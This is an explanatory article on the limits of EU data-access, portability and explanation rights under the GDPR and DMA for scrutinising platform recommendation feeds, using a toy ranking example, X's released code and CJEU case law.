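# Limits of data-access rights for scrutinising platform recommendation algorithms

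## How a feed is ranked and which records it creates

A recommender system is the software an online platform uses to choose and order the posts or videos each user sees. It learns from what people do on the platform, so it uses and produces many records about them. Since May 2018, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main data protection law, has let anyone demand a copy of the personal data that an organisation holds on them. Some users, journalists and researchers have used that right to try to learn why a feed looks the way it does. How far it helps them depends partly on legal limits, such as protections for trade secrets and other people's privacy, and partly on which records exist and whether those records describe the person asking or the system as a whole.

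### From a huge pool of posts to a short feed

A platform rarely has a single recommendation algorithm. In *Auditing Recommender Systems*, Meßmer and Degeling (2023) count at least six YouTube features that make recommendations, including the homepage, the search page and autoplay, each with its own developers and objectives. But a Knight First Amendment Institute paper comparing five platforms finds that all five produce their feeds in the same three stages. They select candidates, rank them, and assemble the feed.

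A platform first uses faster methods to select a candidate set of posts, because running a large model over every post each time someone opens the app would take far too long. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) reports that this set held about 1,700 posts in the code that X, formerly Twitter, released in 2025. Some came from accounts that the user follows, and the rest came from about 35 other sources.

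X has since rebuilt the system. In its May 2026 documentation, X (2026) describes two main sources of candidate posts. One keeps recent posts from followed accounts in memory. The other searches all other posts by similarity. A neural network turns the user's features and history into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and a second network does the same for every post. The search picks the posts whose embeddings best fit the user's. An embedding works like a position on a map with hundreds of dimensions, where people with similar habits are close together. The small demonstration model that X published uses 256 numbers. Once the candidates are collected, filters remove duplicates, old posts, posts from blocked accounts and posts the user has already seen.

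Next, a model predicts how the user would react to each remaining candidate. X's model estimates the probability of fifteen actions, from liking and replying to muting the author or reporting the post. *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, a 2023 essay by the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, explains that such predictions are essentially based on how similar users reacted to similar posts. The predictions are weak for any one person. Narayanan puts the chance that a user engages with a recommended post below 1% on most platforms, and a little over 5% on TikTok.

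The platform now has several predictions per candidate and needs one number to sort by, the ranking score. The common method is a weighted sum. Take a small video platform that uses this formula:

Score = 1 × P(like) + 5 × P(share) + 0.1 × expected minutes watched

P(like) is the predicted probability that the user will like the video, and P(share) is the predicted probability that they will share it. Suppose there are three candidate videos and the feed has room for two.

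| Video | P(like) | P(share) | Expected minutes | Sum | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 0.02 | 3 | 0.20 + 0.10 + 0.30 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.10 | 0.06 | 1 | 0.10 + 0.30 + 0.10 | 0.50 |
| C | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.30 + 0.05 + 0.05 | 0.40 |

The feed shows A, then B, and leaves out C, the video the user is most likely to like. C is left out because the company chose to reward shares and viewing time as well as likes. If the company had set the weight on shares at 10 instead of 5, B would score 0.80 and A 0.70, so B would come first, even though the user and the predictions would be the same.

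*Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026) also distinguishes the predictions, which are forecasts, from the weights, which are the platform's judgement of what each reaction is worth. In X's 2023 formula, a reply counted 13.5, a repost 1 and a like 0.5; in the weights X published in August 2026, a reply counts 5. Copying a post's link counts forty times as much as a like in the same August release, according to Antipov's *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (2026). Facebook once weighted a reshare at 30 times a like, then cut the reshare weight to 1.5 in 2020 after finding that viral posts were more likely to contain misinformation. *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2023) notes that platforms often make such changes. Anyone who obtains an old score therefore also needs the weights used that day to interpret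 it.

Some systems have no short list of weights. *An End-to-End Multi-objective Ensemble Ranking Framework for Video Recommendation* (He, 2025) describes a model from Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, that learns how to merge the predictions and compares the candidates with one another in the process. A video's rank can therefore depend on which other videos were in the candidate set. X's model, by contrast, scores each post without regard to the others in the batch. Weights can also differ between users. *Heterogeneous Multi-treatment Uplift Modeling for Trade-off Optimization in Short-Video Recommendation* (2025) describes a design in which the service calculates values for every user each day, stores them in a database, and works out at each request how much the different responses should count for that user.

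The last stage re-orders the result. X lowers the scores of further posts by the same author, so one account does not fill the feed. It also multiplies the scores of posts from accounts the user does not follow by a factor, which was 0.75 by default in the 2025 code. If that factor applied to B alone, B would fall from 0.50 to 0.375 and C would take its place. Platforms also insert adverts at this point, and sometimes they promote posts by hand. Leaked TikTok documents describe "heating", in which staff push a video into feeds until it reaches a set number of views. The three-video platform makes none of these changes, so its order stays A, then B.

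### What one visit leaves behind

Even this toy feed involves ten kinds of record.

| Record | In the example | Whom or what it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Account details | The age, country and language that the user entered | The user |
| Behaviour logs | Earlier likes, shares and minutes watched | The user |
| Impression log | A in first place, B in second, and the time | The user |
| Interest labels | "Cooking", or the number of a group of similar accounts | The user |
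| User embedding | A few hundred numbers without names | The user, as one model represents them |
| Predictions and scores | Nine predictions and the scores 0.60, 0.50 and 0.40 | The user in relation to each video |
| Candidate set | A, B and C | The user's visit |
| Experiment assignment | Membership of a test group with a different share weight | The user; the group's settings describe the system |
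| Weights and code | The weights 1, 5 and 0.1, and the programs that apply them | The system |
| Other users' data | How other people reacted to A, B and C | Those other people |

Behaviour logs make up most of the records. By Narayanan's rough calculation, someone who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years leaves interaction records on more than half a million videos. An impression log is just as necessary for any feed that hides posts the user has seen, but it need not be a readable list. X's documentation mentions a history of served posts and "impression bloom filters". A Bloom filter is a compact data structure used to check whether a particular post has probably appeared before, but nobody can extract the list of posts from it.

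A person could receive their interest labels and embeddings and still learn little from them. Bekavac and Mayer describe a component of X that sorts some 20 million accounts into 145,000 communities, but the released code contains no explanation of what any of these communities means. Embeddings are even harder to interpret, and they can contain sensitive information that is not labelled in any database field. When some users complained that Netflix seemed to choose film thumbnails by race, the company said that it does not ask users for their race. Narayanan argues that both the complaint and the company's statement can be true, since a model can infer something close to race from viewing history alone.

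The 2025 code from X contains a function that uses the company's language model, Grok, to label posts by political leaning. It can log how many left, right and neutral posts each request served, along with the viewer's user ID. Bekavac and Mayer found no sign that the label affects ranking. The logging is off by default, and they could not establish whether X had switched it on, so a user cannot learn from the code whether the company has recorded their political exposure.

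Predictions, scores and candidate sets would be the most useful records for understanding the ranking, but they are probably also the most short-lived. With 1,700 candidates and fifteen predictions for each, X's 2025 design could produce up to 25,500 numbers every time somebody opened the timeline. Most of them are of little use to the platform's feed once it has loaded. If the platform discards them, it loses the evidence that the system considered and rejected video C, which never reached the screen and so does not appear in the impression log.

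The distinction in the last column of the table is less clear in practice. B's 0.06 chance of a share describes one user, but the model derived it from the behaviour of many. An experiment assignment belongs to one person, but it means little without the test group's settings, which Bekavac and Mayer note can differ between groups on X. Personal records can also reveal how the system works. Someone who obtained all nine predictions and the three scores, and who knew that the formula was a weighted sum, could solve three equations for the three weights.

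In August 2026 X began to offer users another kind of record. Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*, which reprints a TechCrunch report, describes an "Under the Hood" page where people can download a file of the labels that X applied to their account or posts during the past calendar month. TechCrunch and Pensler's *Auf GitHub* both report that users need at least ten posts within the last month to qualify. The file is useful to people who suspect that X has limited their reach, but it covers only their own account and posts, so it would not explain to a reader why one post appeared above another.

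### The law and who applies it

The GDPR covers personal data, meaning any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. Most of its duties fall on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process the data. For a feed, that is normally the platform company. Every EU country has at least one supervisory authority, a regulator that handles complaints and can fine a controller or order it to comply. Ireland's authority is especially important because many of the largest platforms have their European headquarters there. People can also sue. When a national court is unsure what the GDPR means, it can ask the Court of Justice of the European Union, whose interpretation binds courts in all member states.

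Three articles matter most for feeds:

- Article 15 entitles people to find out whether a controller processes data about them, to get a copy, and to receive information about matters such as the purposes and the recipients. A demand of this kind is an access request.
- Article 20, the right to portability, lets people receive certain data that they provided in a machine-readable format and pass it to another service.
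- Article 22 gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them.

None of them mentions embeddings or ranking scores, so which of the ten records each article reaches is a matter of interpretation.

### Checking one's own data and auditing a system

These rights belong to individuals and are suited to questions about one person. A good answer to an access request could show a user that the platform has the wrong age on file, or confirm that video B appeared on a particular evening. An auditor wants to know how the system treats people in general. Meßmer and Degeling give the example of whether the timeline shows young adults in a personal crisis an excessive amount of material about self-harm. Even a complete file on one person cannot answer that. The auditor needs data from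 many users, or at least a comparison in which only one thing changes.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Why am I seeing this*, built a tool that lets ordinary users see how adverts vary with a personal trait such as age or location. It invents several people who differ mainly in that trait, visits websites as each of them, and compares the adverts that come back. A real person's data doesn't show what a similar person of a different age would see. Fifteen people tried the tool and were able to test their hunches about why they see certain adverts. The experiment covered adverts and not social media feeds, where a convincing invented user would also need a history of likes and viewing.

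Such comparisons can show that a system behaves in a certain way, but they are much worse at showing why, so Bekavac and Mayer argue for reading the code. They cite a review of 176 algorithm audits, only one of which inspected source code directly, and that one did not concern a recommender. When they read the code X released in 2025, they found thirteen places where the running system depended on something X had left out, including the real values of 30 ranking weights. X published working weights for its newer system in August 2026, which narrowed that gap, but outsiders still cannot confirm that the published code is the code X runs. They would need access to the company's systems to do so. The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, gives regulators and approved researchers partial access under separate rules.

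## Which records a user can copy or transfer

A user of the three-video platform who wants to know why A came first can send the company an access request. Article 15(1) of the GDPR entitles them to their personal data and to information about it, including why the company processes it, who receives it, how long the company expects to keep it, and where it came from if the user did not supply it. Under separate conditions, Article 15(1)(h) also entitles them to information about the logic behind certain automated decisions. Article 15(3) entitles them to a copy of the data. Most of the complaints and queries that Ireland's Data Protection Commission receives concern the right of access, according to its *Data Subject Access Requests*.

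In 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled that a copy of personal data must be a faithful and intelligible reproduction of all the data, not a description of it. The case concerned an Austrian man who had asked CRIF, a credit-information agency, for copies of emails and database extracts containing his data and received a summary. According to the passage of the ruling quoted in Mondaq's *Some useful clarifications on right of access under GDPR*, a person can also claim extracts from documents or databases where these are essential for exercising their rights, with due regard for the rights of others.

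The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's supervisory authorities, takes a similar view. Its *Guidelines 01/2022 on data subject rights* (2023) state that people should receive the actual data, whatever its type or source. In November 2026, Ireland's authority fined Tinder's operator €11 million because the app presented a download tool as a way for users to get a copy of their data without making clear that it left some out (EDPB, *Irish Data Protection Commission fines MTCH EUR 11 million*, 2026). The company is contesting the fine (The Irish Times, *Tinder challenges €11m DPC fine in High Court*, 2026).

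### How a record comes to be about someone

The right to a copy covers only personal data, defined as "any information" relating to an identifiable person. The CJEU's leading cases on that definition concern an exam, residence permits, a credit agency, a bank's staff and a failed lender, so applying them to a recommendation feed requires arguing by analogy.

Peter Nowak failed an accountancy exam in Ireland and asked to see his marked script. The Irish data protection commissioner refused. EU Law Radar recounts the commissioner's arguments, including that an open-book exam would contain no personal information about Nowak and that he did not need to see something he had written himself. The CJEU (2017) decided that his answers and the examiner's comments were his personal data. The court explains in its press release that "any information" includes opinions and assessments as well as facts,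 if the content, purpose or effect of the information links it to a particular person. The exam questions were not Nowak's personal data.

Likes and viewing times in a feed roughly correspond to an exam candidate's answers, interest labels to the examiner's comments, and the scoring formula to the exam questions, which were the same for every candidate.

An earlier case, YS, helps platforms more. Applicants for Dutch residence permits wanted to see internal memos in which officials had set out their details and analysed how immigration law applied to them. In 2014 the CJEU held that the facts about the applicants were personal data but the legal analysis was not. The court reasoned that the right of access lets people check whether data about them is accurate and lawfully used, and that an applicant cannot check a legal analysis in that way. The Irish commissioner relied on the same distinction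 against Nowak, citing the Advocate General's opinion in YS. The CJEU still classed the examiner's comments on Nowak's answers as personal data, so some assessments still count as personal data despite YS.

Logs raise another difficulty because they record what an organisation did with someone's data. A customer of the Finnish bank Pankki S, who had also worked there, learned that colleagues had looked at his records. He asked who had done so, when and why. In 2023 the CJEU held that Article 15(1) entitled him to the dates and purposes of these consultations, but not to the employees' names unless he needed them to exercise his rights effectively. Even then, the employees' rights had to be taken into account. A user has a stronger claim to an impression log than the customer had to the bank's log, because an impression log records what the user saw as well as what the service did. If the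 platform keeps only a Bloom filter, though, it has no readable list to copy.

The record must also relate to someone identifiable. Platforms can file embeddings and logs under an internal number instead of a name, and might argue that this makes the data anonymous. The CJEU addressed a similar arrangement in EDPS v SRB. The Single Resolution Board, the EU agency that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular and passed some of them to the consultancy Deloitte under codes. The CJEU explained in *The Court of Justice clarifies the scope of the concept* (2025) that coded data is not always personal data for everyone who holds it, because the codes may prevent a recipient from identifying anyone. But the Board's duty to inform people about the transfer depended on whether the Board itself could identify them when it collected the comments.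 Chiara (2025) analyses the judgment in *The Court of Justice Upholds a Relative Approach to EU Data Protection Law*.

The judgment concerned a duty to inform under a parallel regulation for EU institutions, not an access request. Its reasoning still makes it hard for a platform to call a user's embedding anonymous if the platform can match it to an account, as it must when using the embedding to build that person's feed. An outside researcher who received the same embedding without the account might hold no personal data.

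### Labels, embeddings and scores

The label "cooking" is still personal data even though it is an inference, not something the user entered, and may be wrong. PANELFIT's *Fairness with respect to data subjects’ rights*, guidance from an EU-funded research project, treats information that an organisation attributes to an identifiable person as personal data even if it is inaccurate. In the CRIF case, the CJEU included information that results from processing someone's data, such as an assessment of their creditworthiness. Letting people find errors is one of the main reasons for having a right of access, and the EDPB's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026) list the accuracy of inferences among the concerns about recommender systems.

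A platform has a better argument for withholding a label when it describes a group. If X's software places an account in one of 145,000 communities, a description of the community is about all its members and perhaps not about any one of them. But the account's membership is about one person, so the user has a good claim to it. The requirement that the copy be intelligible suggests that the platform should also explain what the community's number means, but if a program formed the groups automatically, the company may not know.

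User embeddings are more open to dispute, and none of these cases involved one. The argument for access is that the platform computes the numbers from one person's history and uses them to select what that person sees. Their purpose and effect both link them to the user, and under Nowak one such link is enough. A platform can argue that an embedding is an intermediate step in a calculation, closer to the legal analysis in YS than to a fact about anyone. Each number means nothing outside the model that produced it, so the user can't check whether it is correct. Nowak weakens this objection, because the court counted an exam candidate's answers as his data even though a candidate can't use data protection law to correct wrong ones.

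The argument for access is probably stronger, but a user would learn little from a faithful copy of the embedding, which would be 256 unlabelled numbers. The court said in CRIF that people may need context to understand data an organisation has generated from other data. Here, useful context might be a list of the posts whose embeddings are closest to the user's. The platform could easily calculate that list, but Article 15 entitles people to data the controller holds and does not clearly oblige the controller to create more.

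A platform can rely on YS more directly for ranking scores, because a score of 0.60 comes from applying a rule to estimates about a person, much as the Dutch officials applied rules to facts about a person. But the estimates themselves, such as a 0.06 chance that the user will share video B, are forecasts of one individual's behaviour, much like a credit agency's forecast of whether someone will pay. The EDPB's full guidelines on access favour a broader view of personal data that includes inferred data, and they give the results of a recommendation process as an example.

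The platform might reply that the 0.06 is as much about the video as about the user, and depends on how other people behaved. In Nowak, the court accepted that an examiner's comment could relate to both the examiner and the candidate, which answers part of this objection. The most consistent reading of the cases is that the predictions and final scores are the user's personal data, but the formula connecting them is not. However, the EDPB's guidelines do not bind courts, and a national court could still treat a ranking score as part of the platform's analysis.

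There is some evidence that companies can supply such records. *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025) used access requests by 258 Uber drivers in the UK, where similar rules apply, to study pay and the allocation of work. Uber typically returned 40 to 45 files for each driver, and the researchers say the data revealed profiles and scores from the company's internal systems. This makes it harder to argue that scores are too deeply embedded in a live system to extract for one person, although one company's response about its drivers does not settle what a video platform owes its viewers.

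A bigger obstacle may be that the platform has already deleted the scores. An access request covers only what the controller holds when the request arrives, and under the GDPR's preamble, controllers should not keep personal data solely to answer possible requests. If the platform has kept the scores, their number is a weaker excuse for withholding them. *The new guidelines on data access requests*, an article by the Irish law firm Matheson about the EDPB's draft guidelines, calls it surprising that the board rejected any proportionality limit on the effort a controller must make.

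The user's right to the candidate set is uncertain for other reasons. The system assembled the set because the user opened the app, and the set shows what the system considered for them, including video C. But a bare list of 1,700 posts is mostly information about posts, and some may be there only because they were popular or recent. The user has a stronger claim to candidates the system selected because they were close to the user's embedding, since that selection reflects an inference about the user.

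Experiment assignments are easier to separate from the system's settings. Suppose the company randomly puts a user in a group for which shares count 10 instead of 5. The company could argue that the assignment is purely technical because it reveals nothing about the user's character or habits. But the assignment is recorded against the user's account and changes what they see, which should satisfy the "effect" part of the Nowak test. Article 15(1) would also entitle the user to know that the company uses their data for testing. The copy would not include the group's settings, because they are part of the system.

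### Why the right does not reach weights and code

The weights 1, 5 and 0.1 do not describe any user, and the company did not choose them to evaluate anyone in particular. Doubling the weight on shares puts B first in the user's toy feed, but it can also reorder everyone else's. If such a general effect made the weights personal data, exam questions would be the personal data of every candidate, and the CJEU ruled that they are not. The program code is not personal data for the same reason.

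Article 15(3) does not cover a platform's formula, so the platform can leave the formula out of the copy without relying on an exception for trade secrets. Exceptions matter for records that the right does cover, such as a set of predictions and scores from which someone could calculate the weights.

The best argument for getting the weights through this route relies on CRIF. A score of 0.60 means little to someone who does not know how the company calculated it, so the user could claim that an intelligible copy has to include the formula. That stretches the ruling a long way, because the formula contains no one's data, and the court was discussing extracts that contain a person's data and that the person needs to exercise their rights. A demand for the company's reasoning fits Article 15(1)(h) better.

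Some designs store personal records in what looks like part of the system. The uplift-modelling design calculates values for each user daily, and these are closer to a profile than to a general rule. Many recommenders also store user embeddings as rows in one large table, which the company trains together with the rest of the model. In a December 2024 opinion, the EDPB said that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous, and that the answer depends partly on how likely it is that someone could extract the data. On that view, a user might be entitled to their own row but would not be entitled to the other rows or the code.

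### What a user can take to another service

The right to portability in Article 20 applies only if the user provided the data to the platform, the processing is automated, and the processing is based on the user's consent or a contract with the user. The user can then take the data elsewhere or ask the platform to send it directly to another controller, if technically feasible.

A feed meets the automation requirement for data portability, but the legal basis for processing can still exclude some of its records. Article 20 of the GDPR doesn't apply when controllers process data for their legitimate interests, which they may do if the interests and rights of the people concerned do not outweigh them. If a platform relies on a contract to store a user's likes and on legitimate interests to record how long they paused over each video, it could owe them a portable copy of only the likes. The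 right of access doesn't depend on the legal basis, so the viewing record would still belong in the response to an access request.

"Provided" is the most contested word in Article 20. On a narrow reading, it covers only what the user typed in or uploaded, such as their age, country and videos. In 2017 the Article 29 Working Party, the EDPB's predecessor, adopted a broader reading in its guidelines on portability. It included data a service observes as people use it, such as search histories and location records, but excluded data the service infers or derives from those observations, including the results of personalisation and recommendation.

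Much of this compromise follows from the purpose of Article 20, which is to help people reuse their data and move between services. If portability covered only what they had typed in, a person leaving a video platform after four years would take little more than a profile page. Likes and viewing times come from the user's own activity, and a rival service can use them to infer new interest labels. The old platform produced its inferences itself, and sending them to a competitor would transfer part of its model's value. This reason for excluding inferences comes from competition policy and does not affect whether they are personal data. A user can therefore ask to see the label "cooking" under Article 15 but has no right to transfer it under Article 20.

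Impression logs are hard to classify as either observed or inferred data. If a user watches video A for three minutes, the viewing time is observed data about them. If they scroll past video B in second place, the log records both a little of their behaviour and the platform's decision to show B there. The user could argue that both entries come from using the service, while the platform could answer that the selection and position of B are outputs of its recommendation process. The 2017 guidelines do not settle this question for feeds, but an auditor would need records of the unwatched items as much as the watched ones.

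### Continuous transfers under the Digital Markets Act

An Article 20 request normally produces a single file. The Digital Markets Act (DMA), an EU competition law for the largest digital companies, requires something more like a live connection. It applies only to the listed services of "gatekeepers", companies that the European Commission has designated because many businesses depend on them to reach customers. These services include TikTok, YouTube, Facebook and Instagram. The Commission decided in October 2024 not to designate X.

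Article 6(9) of the DMA requires gatekeepers to give users effective portability of the data they provide or generate through their activity on the service, free of charge and with continuous, real-time access. Users can also authorise another organisation to collect the data. In October 2025 the European Commission and EDPB (2025) published joint draft guidelines on how this duty fits with the GDPR. Under the draft, a user could request past data and a stream of future data together, choose which types to include, and keep the stream running as long as they have an account. The gatekeeper would have to update the data as soon as possible after each new activity.

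The draft also removes some of Article 20's conditions. The gatekeeper's legal basis for processing the data no longer matters, so a platform could not withhold viewing times because it relied on legitimate interests. The duty extends to data that stays on the user's device and to personal data about other people, if the user provided it or generated it through their own activity. Gatekeepers could not make a transfer depend on what the recipient plans to do with the data. A university could therefore, in principle, collect a continuous record from consenting users, although it would have to comply with the GDPR itself.

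None of this gives the recipient access to the ranking model. The European Commission and EDPB count engagement that the gatekeeper observes as transferable, but not data that it derives or infers from users' activity. In the toy example, a live connection could show, perhaps within seconds, that the user watched A for three minutes and liked it, but not A's score of 0.60, the interest label "cooking" or the weight on shares. A year of such data would show how the user's behaviour changed, and possibly what the platform showed them if impressions count as observed data, but not how the platform calculated its scores.

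A user could argue that the scores are "generated through the activity" of the person who opens the app, since the platform would not calculate them otherwise. The wording of Article 6(9) allows this reading, and the draft's contrary interpretation does not bind the CJEU. But if every number that activity triggers were portable, the exclusion of inferred data would exclude almost nothing. Bitkom (2025), a German digital industry association, wants the final guidelines to state more clearly that the duty does not cover inferred and derived data. It also objects that the draft goes beyond Article 20 by including data on users' devices.

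The Data Transfer Initiative's *The DMA-GDPR joint guidelines* (2025) criticises the draft for the opposite reason, which is that the draft almost entirely overlooks Article 20 and does not explain when a direct transfer is "technically feasible". This gap matters most to users of non-gatekeeper platforms, who can rely only on Article 20. The consultation drew over 100 contributions, according to the European Commission's *Commission and EDPB publish contributions to the consultation* (2026). In May 2026 a Commission spokesperson said the final text should appear by the end of the year, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission to publish guidelines on relationship between DMA and GDPR* (2026).

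Another DMA provision, Article 6(11), requires Alphabet, Google's parent company, to share ranking, query, click and view data with competitors that want to improve their own search engines. In a letter about the Commission's plans for enforcing that duty, addressed to the Commission, Talus (2026), the EDPB's chair, discusses how to anonymise searchers' personal data. The provision gives users no right to a copy of the data and does not apply to social media feeds.

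### The ten records compared

The Article 20 column applies only where the platform relies on consent or a contract. The DMA separates observed from inferred data in the same way but does not have that condition.

| Record | Copy under Article 15 | Transfer under Article 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Account details | Covered | Covered if the user supplied them |
| Behaviour logs | Covered | Covered under regulators' guidance |
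| Impression log | Covered if the platform keeps a readable one | Disputed, especially for items the user scrolled past |
| Interest labels | Covered | Outside, except interests the user chose |
| User embedding | Disputed, with the stronger arguments for access | Outside |
| Predictions and scores | Disputed, and available only while the platform stores them | Outside |
| Candidate set | Disputed, and available only while the platform stores it | Outside |
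| Experiment assignment | Disputed for the assignment; outside for the group's settings | Outside |
| Weights and code | Outside, except possibly values calculated for one user | Outside |
| Other users' data on how they reacted to A, B and C | Outside | Outside |

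## The right to an explanation, and whether a feed counts as a decision

A copy of the user's data leaves out the weights 1, 5 and 0.1, so a user who wants the company's reasoning has to rely instead on Article 15(1)(h). That provision requires a controller to tell people whether it makes automated decisions about them and, if it does, to give them "meaningful information about the logic involved" and explain the significance and expected consequences of the processing. This is the closest the GDPR comes to a right to ask why A came first, but the duty clearly applies only to the automated decisions that Article 22 describes.

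Article 22 of the GDPR covers solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. The preamble's examples are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without human involvement. A controller may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises them, or the person has explicitly consented. A controller that relies on a contract or consent must let the person ask for human intervention, express their view and contest the result.

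Article 15(1)(h) requires controllers to provide information about the logic involved "at least in those cases" covered by Article 22. This could mean that they also owe it for some other automated processing, or only that they may volunteer it. Metikoš (2023), a doctoral researcher at the University of Amsterdam, notes that academics have argued over the point for some time. EU regulators' 2018 guidance on automated decisions describes explanations outside Article 22 as good practice, not as a duty. The words "at least" could matter a great deal for a feed, because its ranking is plainly automated but may not have significant enough effects to fall under Article 22.

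### When a score is itself the decision

SCHUFA is a German credit agency that sells lenders scores estimating how likely a person is to repay. A rejected loan applicant asked SCHUFA for the data behind a negative score. The agency disclosed the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights. It argued that it had not made a decision, since the lender chose whether to grant the loan.

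The CJEU rejected that argument in December 2023. It held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. Otherwise, the court reasoned, the law could leave people without an explanation. The agency would not owe one because it had not made the decision, and the lender could not give one because it did not know how the agency had calculated the score.

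A video platform would find it harder to use SCHUFA's argument, because the same company calculates the ranking score and acts on it. The individual predictions, such as the 0.06 chance of a share, seem more like preparation for a decision than decisions. The ruling matters more for a site that ranks job applicants for recruiters. If recruiters open only the first ten profiles, the site's ranking may count as the decision, even though a person makes the final choice.

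### What an explanation has to contain

The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) is the main authority on what an explanation must contain. A mobile phone operator refused a customer, called CK in the judgment, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy enough. Austria's data protection authority ordered the agency to explain the logic involved. The agency challenged the order, claiming a trade secret, and in 2019 the Federal Administrative Court ruled against it. The agency had told CK her score and said that it gave certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting", but the court considered this too little for her to understand the result.

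CK received nothing more. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that the agency had already done enough, so she went to court again. That court appointed an expert, who listed what she should get:

- the personal data that the agency had processed
- the mathematical formula
- the value that the formula had assigned to her for each factor
- the ranges within which different data received the same value

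The expert also wanted the agency to list the scores it had calculated under the same rule in the six months before and after it scored CK, to check whether its account was accurate. The Vienna court had good reason to want this check, because the score the agency had sent CK indicated very good credit, yet she had been refused a €10 contract because of its actual assessment.

The CJEU recognised a "genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated mechanism worked and of the result in the person's own case, but it did not adopt the expert's list. The controller must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, concisely and intelligibly enough for the person to understand which of their data it used. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard on its own. Complicated calculations do not excuse a controller from giving an explanation.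 For profiling like CK's, the court suggested that it could be enough to tell the person how far different data about them would have changed the result.

The CJEU based this standard on the explanation's main purpose, which it said is to let people use their rights under Article 22 to express a view and contest the decision. They cannot do this properly without understanding the reasons. This standard suits CK better than it would suit an auditor, who could do more with the formula and a year of other people's scores. The ruling does not forbid a controller from sending a formula along with an explanation, but it gives users little support for demanding one. If the controller claims that the information would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must submit that information to the supervisory authority or court, which decides how much the person may see.

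The phrase "actually applied" may be the most useful part of the judgment for recommender systems. The CJEU required Dun & Bradstreet to explain how it had reached the result that lost CK the contract, even though it had sent her a different result. By the same reasoning, a platform could not answer a user's request with a help page about how feeds generally work if it had ranked that user's videos in another way.

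### A counterfactual for video A

Suppose that A is a gardening video, and that the platform predicts A's viewing time with a simple rule: one tenth of the time the user spent on gardening videos last week. The user watched 30 minutes of them, which produces the 3 expected minutes in the original example and a score of 0.60. A stays ahead of B, which scores 0.50, as long as

0.20 + 0.10 + 0.1 × (gardening minutes ÷ 10) > 0.50

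The left side is A's score, which exceeds 0.50 when the user has watched more than 20 minutes of gardening videos. The platform could therefore explain that A came first because the user had watched 30 minutes of them, and that B would have come first if the user had watched less than 20.

| Gardening videos last week | A's expected minutes | A's score | Feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 3 | 0.60 | A, B |
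| 15 minutes | 1.5 | 0.45 | B, A |
| 5 minutes | 0.5 | 0.35 | B, C |

This explanation shows the user which part of their history mattered and roughly how much they would have to change to get a different feed. They may also discover a mistake. Someone who has never watched a gardening video would have reason to suspect that another person has been using their account.

The table holds the other predictions fixed, which a real system would not do. A user who watched less gardening would probably also have a lower chance of liking A, so the platform would need to change the viewing history, run the model again and check the new order. The method would also work without a short list of weights, as in a system like Kuaishou's, which learns how to combine its predictions. But it needs the model and the inputs from that evening. The CJEU dealt with companies that find their calculations too complicated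 to explain, and did not address companies that have deleted the model or inputs needed to repeat them.

The explanation leaves out the company's own choices. B would also have come first if the weight on shares had been above 7.5 instead of 5, with no change in the user's behaviour. The CJEU suggested varying the personal data, but the weight is not personal data, so a platform could follow the suggestion and present the ranking as entirely the result of the user's habits. A user could reply that the "principles actually applied" include the company's decision to reward shares and viewing time as well as likes. This is a good argument, and it would probably oblige the platform to name the three factors and indicate how much each matters, though perhaps not to disclose the numbers.

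Experiments complicate the answer further. A user in the test group with a share weight of 10 would have needed more than 40 minutes of gardening videos to put A on top, so the platform would owe different explanations to two people with identical histories. If it sent both the standard explanation, the person in the test group would be in much the same position as CK.

Even an accurate counterfactual covers only one pair of videos on one evening. The user would still not know why the platform selected these three videos as candidates, or what else in their history would have changed the order.

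### Whether an ordinary feed has significant effects

A user has a right to this explanation only if Article 22 covers the feed or courts interpret "at least" broadly. No employee of the toy platform reviews the order of A and B, so the feed easily meets the requirement that a decision be solely automated. The dispute is mostly about whether the feed affects the user significantly enough.

In its draft guidelines on the DSA and the GDPR, the EDPB (2025) uses the test from the regulators' 2018 guidance, under which the effects must be "sufficiently great or important to be worthy of attention". The decision must have the potential to significantly affect a person's circumstances, behaviour or choices, have a prolonged or permanent impact on them or, in the most extreme cases, lead to exclusion or discrimination. The draft accepts economic and social effects as well as legal ones, and gives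 recommender systems for housing and job offers as examples. If a job site never shows someone the vacancies they are qualified for, they lose the chance to apply and may never find out that the vacancies existed.

The EDPB adopted the final version in September 2026. It kept the position that "it cannot be excluded" that showing someone specific content is an Article 22 decision, particularly where the consequences could be serious. This cautious wording leaves open whether an ordinary entertainment feed qualifies.

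Meta objected strongly to the draft, arguing that Article 22 is a narrow prohibition for decisions about matters such as credit, health services, jobs and university places, and that ordinary recommender systems fall outside it. It also complains that the draft repeatedly implies that "any recommender system" could be covered. This overstates the EDPB's position, since the draft refers to "some cases" and to serious consequences. Meta cites three paragraphs of the SCHUFA judgment as requiring a "determinative decision". The EDPB cites the same paragraphs for the opposite point, and its reading is better because one of them refers to the "broad scope" of the concept of a decision. However, even if a feed can count as a decision, Meta could still be right that the effects of most feeds are too small for Article 22 to apply.

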